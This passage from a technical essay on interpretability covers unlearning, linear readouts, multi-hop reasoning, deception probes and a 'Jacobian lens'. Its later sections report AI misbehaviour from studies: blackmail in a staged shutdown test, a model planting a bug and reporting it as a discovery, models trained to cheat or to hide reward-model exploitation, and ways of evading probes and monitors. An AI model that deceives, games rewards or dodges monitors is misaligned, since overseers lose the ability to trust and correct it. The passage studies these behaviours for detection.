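For invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before, the ratio was still high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods, which is not far above guessing. They conclude that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

Damage to a model is not evidence that the knowledge has been removed. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent, the model still recovered most of the unlearned years after further training. Linear probes can also mislead, because they do poorly on models treated with RMU even though prompts designed to get round the safeguards can still extract the information.

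In another experiment, Deeb and Roger controlled where a model stored facts by training only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays. They then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, but training on other birthdays brought it back to 83 per cent. The first half had kept the facts while the second half suppressed them. Such retraining can still fail to recover hidden knowledge, for instance if a model suppresses each fact in a different place, so low accuracy afterwards doesn't prove that the facts were removed.

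### Leaving the knowledge out

The most robust results come from models that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger had dismissed filtering the training data and repeating pretraining as impractical. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data that excluded biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two listed terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version used a small classifier to check those documents again. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

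O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains an existing model so that its hidden states for harmful text are at right angles to the original ones. Circuit breaking aims to erase all linearly encoded information about that text, so it is the closest of these weight changes to linear erasure.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of circuit breaking and the other methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

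Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but every defence failed when attackers combined supplied information with further training. The models were also much weaker than frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50 per cent on a four-option test of the relevant biology, where guessing scores 25. Filtering also requires training a new model if the existing one already has the knowledge.

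### Damage to other relations

Linear erasure might also damage facts it was not meant to affect. Christ and colleagues found that operators for different relations often extract the same broad property. Erasing the directions that one operator uses could therefore damage the model's knowledge of other relations too.

I infer that two operators can extract the same property, such as a country, from different directions if the hidden state holds more than one copy of it. Erasing one copy might then do little harm, but it would also remove little of the knowledge.

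A direct test would be to erase each operator's directions in turn and measure the model's accuracy on every other relation, using the same number of random directions as a control. If the inference is right, the loss in accuracy should be largest among relations whose operators can replace one another. Repeating the test with LEACE would show how much of this loss is avoidable, since LEACE removes fewer directions than there are classes. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while an older method that repeatedly trains linear classifiers and deletes the directions they use removed 360.

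LEACE can also disturb properties that share no direction with the erased one. In the example with trumpeters and guitarists, instrument and genre each had their own number, but LEACE changed the genre number for everyone because genre and instrument were correlated. The sign of the genre number still gave the genre, but a later layer that relied on its exact value would have received the wrong input.

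### Where linear methods help

Linear methods are fully adequate only when the goal is linear erasure. Linear erasure is enough when only a linear classifier trained in the usual way will use the representations, as in some hiring or moderation systems built on a text encoder. It is also useful in experiments. If a small linear erasure changes a language model's behaviour much more than a random erasure does, that is good evidence that the model was using the property.

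For full erasure and unlearning, a linear probe is useful mainly for detecting failure. If the probe can still recover a dangerous fact for subjects left out of its training, the developer has not removed that fact. If the probe finds nothing, the developer must also try nonlinear probes and further training, because the model may still contain the fact in a form the linear probe can't read or in weights that currently have no effect on the hidden states.

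## Can linear maps follow multi-step reasoning?

An auditor who can read single facts may be unable to follow how a model combines them. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can work out that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate result, Texas, the bridge entity. If each hop has a relation operator, it seems one could chain the operators.

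### Chaining two operators

Let *W*₁ and *b*₁ form the operator from cities to states, and *W*₂ and *b*₂ the operator from states to capitals. Feeding the output of the first into the second gives

> *W*₂(*W*₁*s* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*W*₂*W*₁)*s* + (*W*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

Composing two affine maps gives another affine map, so a single affine map could in principle answer a two-step question. Its rank can't exceed the lower of the two original ranks. If *W*₁ has rank 50 and *W*₂ has rank 30, the product has rank 30 at most.

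In Paccanaro and Hinton's system, "+3" followed by "+4" is the same rotation as "+7". Chaining works there because the digits' vectors serve as both inputs and outputs. Relation operators don't meet this condition. In an example from Xia and Kalita, the operator takes a subject's hidden state from layer 7 and approximates the state at the last layer.

For example, suppose hidden states have four numbers. The first two identify the state, with (1, 0) for Texas and (0, 1) for California, and the last two hold its capital, with (1, 0) for Austin and (0, 1) for Sacramento. By the middle layers, the model's hidden state for the word "Texas" is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the second operator uses only the last two numbers. But the first operator returns (1, 0, 0, 0) for Dallas, which is enough to predict the word "Texas" but doesn't include the capital. The second operator's input is therefore all zeros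 in the positions it uses, and *W*₂*W*₁ is zero.

The missing numbers come from the early and middle layers, where Rohweder and colleagues suggest that something like a lookup fills in a subject's attributes. A matrix could also do this, but it would need an entry for each state and its capital, and eight reference cities are too few to estimate those entries.

An auditor can avoid this problem by letting the model do the lookup. The auditor reads "Texas" with the first operator, gives the model the word "Texas" in a new prompt, and applies the second operator to the resulting hidden state. If one operator is right 80 per cent of the time, the other is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain is right 72 per cent of the time. The first operator also predicts only one token, which may not be enough to identify the state, since four state names begin with "New".

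This procedure shows what the model's separate facts imply. It doesn't show whether the model combines them when someone asks the two-step question.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known evidence that a model can combine relations comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs made of 30 million features, few of which are active on any one text and many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then worked out which features influenced which others on this prompt, and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin".

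Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested its account on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

They also replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state.

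The swap resembles the edits described earlier because each feature adds fixed vectors to the model's later layers in proportion to its activity. So in this prompt, the model represents its intermediate result as directions that one can add and subtract, although the steps that produce and use that result are nonlinear. An auditor with a linear readout for US states could in principle have detected "Texas" at this intermediate step.

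The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas, so seeing "Texas" wouldn't prove that the answer depended on it. The example was also chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The finding does extend beyond Claude. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of such graphs, cites work that found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

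### How often the bridge entity appears

Earlier studies tested many more questions with cruder tools. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, from the song to its singer, they scored the vocabulary with the hidden state at the end of the song's title and checked whether "Stevie" scored higher than in a similar prompt that didn't describe Stevie Wonder. It did in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

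To test the second hop, they adjusted the hidden state to raise that score and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the one it gives when asked about Stevie Wonder by name. It did in 60 per cent of cases, again compared with 50 by chance. Both tests succeeded in about 40 per cent, against 25 by chance. Results varied a lot between question types, and for up to 23 per cent of the types, more than 80 per cent of prompts showed evidence of two-step reasoning. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

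In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined when each result appears. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", since those might not need two steps. They then read hidden states with Patchscopes, the nonlinear method that inserts a state into another prompt and has the model describe it. The table covers three of their six models, and its middle columns give the share of correctly answered questions for which each result was readable and the average layer at which it first appeared.

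| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the end of the first hop | Answer, at the last word | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 56% |

The last column covers questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. Biran and colleagues suspected that by the time the model had found the bridge entity, the remaining layers no longer held the second fact. To test this, they copied the last word's hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and reran the model from there, so the state passed through some layers a second time. They counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs, so some repairs may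 be luck, and the figures are best read as upper limits.

In early layers, Patchscopes often found the bridge entity when scoring the vocabulary directly did not rank it near the top. An auditor who relied on direct scoring would have concluded too soon that the model hadn't taken the first step. Another linear map might still have found the entity, because direct scoring uses only one.

Longer chains are harder to follow. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, on four-hop questions that the model answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at the last word around layer 4, on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, around layer 6. This reversal didn't appear with two hops.

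Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. If so, a monitor that checks for each intermediate result in order could miss or misread the reasoning. A correct answer readable at layer 4 might also be a guess based on the question's wording, since a question about countries and leaders suggests a few likely answers.

### Why the second step fails

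Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested linearity more directly. They trained eight-layer models from scratch on invented facts and on two-hop questions built from some of those facts. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions, but failed when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own and never as the second step of a question.

By layer 5, the models had computed the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the hidden state at the relation's position in layer 5 to the final state at the same position. The fit was almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions, where they used the position of the second relation.

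They conclude that the upper layers mostly learn to convert an answer that is already present into an output, which is a nearly linear operation. A two-hop question requires those layers to look something up, which training on single facts never taught them to do.

The poor linear fit may have another cause. In layer 5, the bridge entity is at the first relation's position, and attention may not yet have brought it to the second. A map that takes only the second position as input would then lack necessary information, whether or not the remaining computation is linear. A fairer test would use both positions as input.

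Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy that follows from this diagnosis. They made the model's top four layers share weights with its bottom four, so that it looped through the same layers twice, and it could then answer all four types of two-hop question.

Large models have the same weakness when they can't write out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked open models questions that chain facts from Wikidata, using only facts that each model got right when asked about them separately. When they had to recall the facts, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron got 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions right, and at most 12 per cent of those with four or more hops. When the facts were in the prompt, all three got every two-hop question right and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions.

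That ability isn't automatic either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results for models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The test gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Transformers scored about 50 per cent, compared with 33 for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of other text.

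Familiar facts may be easier to combine than new ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one was a real fact. A model might therefore combine an edited fact with its older knowledge but still fail to combine two edited facts.

The newest models can take more steps. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts that required an immediate answer. For several prompts, a model had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The harder versions described Belgrade instead of naming it.

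| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

From an informal test, Subramani estimates that Astra can follow roughly four or five hops and Sol two or three, though Astra may have skipped some steps. Subramani's tentative explanation is that Astra is a looped transformer, which can retrieve facts from its early layers several times. This fits experiments by Biran and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, in which a second pass helped.

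A model that can take five steps silently does more reasoning that its written output doesn't reveal, so readouts become more valuable to auditors. But if the model uses the same layer several times, an operator built for one pass might not work on the next.

### Circles, helices and curves

Following a chain of reasoning also requires reading each intermediate result, and some results don't lie along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles.

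Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. A single weighted sum can give each day a different value, but a threshold on that value can separate only the day with the highest or lowest value from the rest. Two weighted sums are enough to single out any day. The dot product of a day's vector with Wednesday's is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for its neighbours and less for the others. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Wednesday, and the same method works for each of the other days.

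So a circle is no obstacle to a linear auditor, who only needs an operator of rank 2 instead of rank 1. "Two days later" is linear as well, since it is a rotation by about 103 degrees. The difficulty begins when the number of days also varies. If *x* is the angle of the starting day and *y* is the angle to add, then

> cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The right-hand side contains products, which an affine map of the two vectors can't compute. The auditor can still read the starting day, the number of days and, once the model has computed it, the result.

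Numbers can combine a line with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe how models represent them as helices. A simple helix for a number *n* is

> (*n*, cos 36*n*°, sin 36*n*°)

The last two entries repeat every time *n* grows by 10, so 17 and 27 share a point on the circle but differ in the first entry. The first entry and the circle make different properties of *n* easy to read. For example, a threshold on the circle can pick out all the numbers that end in 7, which no single threshold on *n* can do.

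Adding a fixed number to *n* is an affine map, because it shifts the first entry and rotates the other two. This may help to explain why arithmetic was the exception when Christ and colleagues tried to produce operators for relations left out of training. For relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", the operators produced by their compressed structure gave the correct answer 96 per cent of the time on average. Performance fell sharply when random vectors replaced the relations' own. Adding two numbers that both vary is not affine, because rotating one circle by the other's angle again requires multiplying entries together. Operators for fixed additions therefore don't show how the model itself adds.

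*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a more complicated curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To decide where to break a line of text, the model tracks how many characters the line already contains, and it represents this count along a curve that bends through several dimensions. If hidden states can't grow without limit, the bends let neighbouring counts lie further apart than they could on a straight line. Here too, an auditor can use several linear readouts, each for a different range of counts.

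Curved representations are harder to edit than to read. Replacing Monday's vector with Thursday's works, but moving only halfway gives a vector near the centre of the circle of days. It is about 22 per cent as long as a real day's vector and doesn't represent the days in between. An auditor who scales an edit down to limit its side effects could give the model a vector that doesn't represent any day.

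### Codes that depend on size

Some encodings can't be read linearly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that had to repeat a sequence. Small networks used the same directions for every item and distinguished the positions by giving each its own order of magnitude.

Take a sequence of two items, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 1 or −1, and suppose the network stores them in one number:

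> *h* = *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂

The sign of *h* gives the first item, *x*₁. The second item is 1 when *h* is 1.1 or −0.9, and −1 when *h* is 0.9 or −1.1. In increasing order of *h*, its values are therefore −1, 1, −1 and 1, so a single threshold gets at most three of the four cases right. Subtracting *x*₁ from *h* and taking the sign of the remainder still recovers the second item in every case.

This code defeats a linear auditor in a way that circles and helices don't, but it's unclear how much that matters for language models. The networks in the study were small, and a recurrent network has to carry the whole sequence in one state. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack them together like this.

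### The price of a more flexible reader

Nonlinear readers might decode such codes, but a reader that can compute anything may itself compute a step of reasoning that the model never took.

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability research. To test an algorithm, researchers match its variables to parts of the network's hidden states, then change a variable in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, both should give the same output. Replacing Texas with California is a test of this kind.

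Matching a network to an algorithm depends on a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables, and most researchers use linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, so a successful match is no longer evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

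For example, suppose a model goes straight from Dallas to Austin without representing Texas. A flexible map can label the model's hidden state for "Austin" as "Texas" and its state for "Sacramento" as "California". The auditor changes "Texas" to "California", converts the result back into a hidden state, and gets the state for "Sacramento". The model then answers "Sacramento" and passes the test, even though the knowledge of which capital belongs to which state was in the auditor's map.

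Lindsey and colleagues had some protection against this mistake, because they labelled and grouped their features before they measured the effects of the swaps.

Even a linear map could memorise labels for fifty capitals, because GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. The audit procedure described earlier guards against this with tests on new subjects and shuffled data. Linearity makes these tests easier to pass for a map that has captured the relation and harder to pass by accident, but it is still an assumption about how the model encodes information. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without that assumption, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

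Their proof concerns maps of unlimited power, so a simple nonlinear reader can still be informative. The rule for *h* above needs only one subtraction and two comparisons. If a reader that simple works on new sequences and fails when the labels are shuffled, it is much better evidence than a large network with the same accuracy.

### What a failed reading means

If a linear readout doesn't find "Texas" while a model answers the question about Dallas, an auditor can't tell why from that result alone. The model may have used a shortcut or guessed. It may also have represented Texas at another layer or an earlier word, in more dimensions than the readout covers, or in a form that no linear map can read.

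The auditor can rule out some of them by trying every layer and position, then allowing the readout several dimensions. If the readout still fails, the auditor can try a small nonlinear reader with the controls above. An intervention can add evidence without a readout. If copying the hidden state at "Oakland" into the position of "Dallas" changes the answer to "Sacramento", the answer depends on information at that position, although this doesn't show that the model represents the U.S. state separately from its capital.

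How strongly a failed readout suggests that the model skipped a step also depends on how often the readout succeeds when the step occurs. An auditor can estimate this success rate on prompts where the step is known to occur, for example because other interventions have confirmed it. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the model used Texas, and the readout never produces Texas when the model didn't use it. If the readout detects half of the real cases, a failure lowers the probability that the model used Texas from 50 to 33 per cent. If it detects 95 per cent of them, the probability falls to about 5 per cent.

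## Can linear readouts expose deception and hidden goals?

When a model answers the question about Dallas, the auditor knows in advance that the intermediate result should be "Texas", but someone looking for deception usually doesn't know what the model might be hiding, or whether it is hiding anything.

Deception is also harder to define than a fact. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would wrongly conclude that the tool had produced that answer. Whether this counts as deception depends on why the model left the conflict out.

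Researchers build a relation operator from pairs that hold no matter who asks, such as Miles Davis and trumpet. No such list of pairs exists for deception, because a sentence like "All the tests passed" can be true, mistaken or a lie, depending on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

No linear map can compute from a model's claim and its belief whether the two contradict each other, because the answer depends on their combination, like the product *ab* in the earlier example of honest and lying answers. An auditor can instead read the belief from the hidden state and compare it with the text. But this comparison wouldn't reveal the model's purpose, and it would miss cases like the rigged tool, where the model misleads by omission. A linear probe for deception can work only if the model has already computed something like "this is misleading" in a linearly readable form,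 or if some other linearly readable clue tends to accompany deception.

### Probes trained on examples

A simple linear probe multiplies each token's hidden state *h* by a vector *w*, averages the results, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold:

> score = average over tokens of *w* · *h*

One way to choose *w* is to subtract the average hidden state for honest responses from the average for deceptive ones. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts *w* until the scores predict the labels as well as possible.

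In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared several such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes in situations unlike the training data, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. Performance was relatively similar when the task was to separate deceptive responses from honest ones.

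Unrelated transcripts help show how often a probe would raise false alarms in ordinary use. But a probe that only detects talk of share trading could also do well on them, so honest responses in the same situations as the deceptive ones are a better test of whether a probe detects deception.

False alarms matter a great deal if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of the deceptive responses but also flags 1 per cent of the others. In a million responses, the probe would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

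A readout labelled "deception" may also fail to track deception. A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once, and researchers often label these features automatically. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled as deception failed in clear cases of strategic lying, either because the labels were poor or because the deception was spread over many features. In insider-trading scenarios, plots of the features did show some clear differences between responses in which a Llama model made the trade, found it without making it, or did neither. But those categories describe what the model did about the trade, not whether it lied.

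### Why verified examples are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Bluffing in poker counts as strategic, but an opossum playing dead does not, because it is following an instinct.

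In many test cases, the model could be giving a misleading response without intending to deceive. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the first model for favouring some nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been concealing its reasons, or might only have learned a habit of wording.

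Because models tend not to deceive, researchers often place them in fictional scenarios that encourage it, but a model may treat such a scenario as role-play. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another context may still be answering honestly.

These ambiguities affect what a probe learns. If all the deceptive examples are role-play and the honest ones aren't, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting role-play and then miss a model that deceives its developers during ordinary work.

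One workaround is to detect lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motives. Kretschmar and colleagues took this approach in Liars' Bench, a set of tests for lie detectors, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. Another workaround is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They think these and other workarounds are valuable but insufficient by themselves.

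### Probes in a deployed model

Monitoring is easier when people can label the examples by reading them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. The probes use hidden states that Gemini already computes, so they add very little computation.

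Averaging scores over tokens worked poorly on long prompts. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 5 and every other token scores −1. If the passage has 20 tokens, the average is 0.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but about −0.99 in a prompt of 10,000. The highest token score is 5 in both prompts.

Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe, MultiMax, that takes maximums:

> score = sum over heads of [the highest *v* · MLP(*h*) among all tokens]

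Each head has its own vector *v*, and the heads share the small MLP. Both the MLP and the maximum are nonlinear. MultiMax did better on long prompts than earlier probes that used an MLP but averaged over tokens. At least part of the improvement therefore came from how the probe combined tokens rather than from a more complicated reading of each one.

The best way to combine tokens may depend on the task. McKenzie and colleagues found that plain averaging was among the best methods for detecting high-stakes conversations, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts. An attention-based average, which gives some tokens more weight than others, was also among the best, and it rivalled language models trained as monitors while using up to a million times less computation. On Gemini, however, Kramár and colleagues found that attention-based averages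 raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

Their best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when prompted to classify the same inputs, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest, about 8 per cent of prompts, to Flash. This system made fewer errors than either method alone, though the uncertainty was large. A second monitor could similarly screen out a deception probe's false alarms, provided that monitor could recognise deception.

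The probes didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts. A monitor can also fail if developers train a model against it, because the model may learn to avoid triggering it without changing its behaviour.

### A lens for anything the model might say

Each of these probes tests for something its builders chose in advance. The Jacobian lens needs neither labels nor a named relation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They designed it to find the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

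For each layer, they compute one matrix:

> *J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*)

Here *t*′ is either the same position as *t* or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. The lens then applies the model's usual output step:

> Jacobian lens = output step(*Jh*)

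The lens ranks the whole vocabulary. Averaging across texts is meant to separate what a hidden state represents from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose moving the hidden state along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in 30 per cent of texts, but raises the score of "8" by 2 only in the 1 per cent that ask about legs. The average effects are 0.6 and 0.02, so the lens links the direction to "spider".

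The method extends the Jacobians of Hernandez and colleagues but averages over general text instead of prompts about one relation. Unlike a relation operator, the lens has no constant *b*, so it has no default answer such as "guitar". It also doesn't need the scaling factor *β*, because the output step brings *Jh* to a standard scale and doubling *J* wouldn't change the result.

Averaging also causes the lens to miss a direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half. The opposite effects cancel, as they do with the product *ab*.

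Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, which is equivalent to leaving out *J*, and with the tuned lens, which learns a map that predicts the model's output. On a question whose intermediate result was Mars and whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from well before the middle of what they call the workspace layers, the range where the Jacobian lens gives meaningful results. The Jacobian lens was the best of the three at recovering intermediate results but the worst at predicting the next word.

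### Testing the lens on reasoning

To check whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Let the columns of *V* be the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

> *c* = *V*⁺*h*
>
> new *h* = *h* + *V*(*c* with its entries exchanged − *c*)

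If *c* is (3, 0.5), the edit changes it to (0.5, 3) and leaves unchanged everything at right angles to the two directions. The model then answered "6".

On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model computed the answer from the swapped concept, and that the swaps did not work merely because the "ant" direction already contained some "6".

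The lens also showed the steps of longer calculations. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order through successive layers.

Another experiment tested whether the lens's directions matter more than the rest of the hidden state. For an intermediate concept such as China, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

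| What the swap changed | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| the lens's directions for the two words | 60% |
| the lens part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| the remainder | 28% |
| the remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

For these questions, then, the lens covers a small part of the hidden state that has most of the effect on the answer.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now said French, and when asked to name a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But the swap did not affect the more routine task of continuing the passage, which the model still did in fluent Spanish.

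In one test, the model broke lines at about the right length, but its running count of characters didn't appear in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the model had to state the count or reason with it.

This limits what an auditor can conclude from an empty readout. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model might carry out a well-practised misbehaviour in the same routine way, without the lens showing any sign of it. They cannot predict which tasks will involve the lens's directions.

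### One word, several meanings

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the situation as staged.

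Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the lens's directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing and artificiality. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

This is evidence that recognising the test had contributed to the model's good behaviour, though it still declined in 93 per cent of runs. However, the list included "fake", "sham" and the beginning of "false", which could also help the model represent deceit, so removing them may have weakened more than its awareness of the test.

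The word "fake" also appeared in other audits. When Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, "fake" indicated that the model had recognised someone else's deception. Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery, and "fake" appeared as it began to do so. In the blackmail test, the word referred to the situation.

An auditor therefore can't tell from the word alone whether a model is deceiving, has detected deception or is representing its situation as a test. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they relate to one another.

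Suspicious words in a readout can also come from the prompt. In another audit, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. The lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything, which the researchers attribute to a system prompt that described tool calls as private. The word "secret" appeared just after the wrong output. These individual cases don't show how often the same words appear when a model is doing nothing wrong.

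### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tested models with known faults. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained one model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on coding tasks where it learned to cheat, and had finally given it safety training that removed only some of the misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts, made it begin its reply with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" near the top of the lens's ranking. These words were common for all three altered versions and almost absent for a clean model.

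They were already common after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating. The lens may therefore have detected a disposition to cheat that the documents created, or only the model's exposure to a lot of text about cheating. The signal grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank after safety training, which suggests that it reflected more than this exposure.

Marks and colleagues had trained the other model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The lens's top 25 words at the start of its responses often included "reward" or "bias", even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to a model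 without the hidden objective, or when the logit lens was applied to the model with it.

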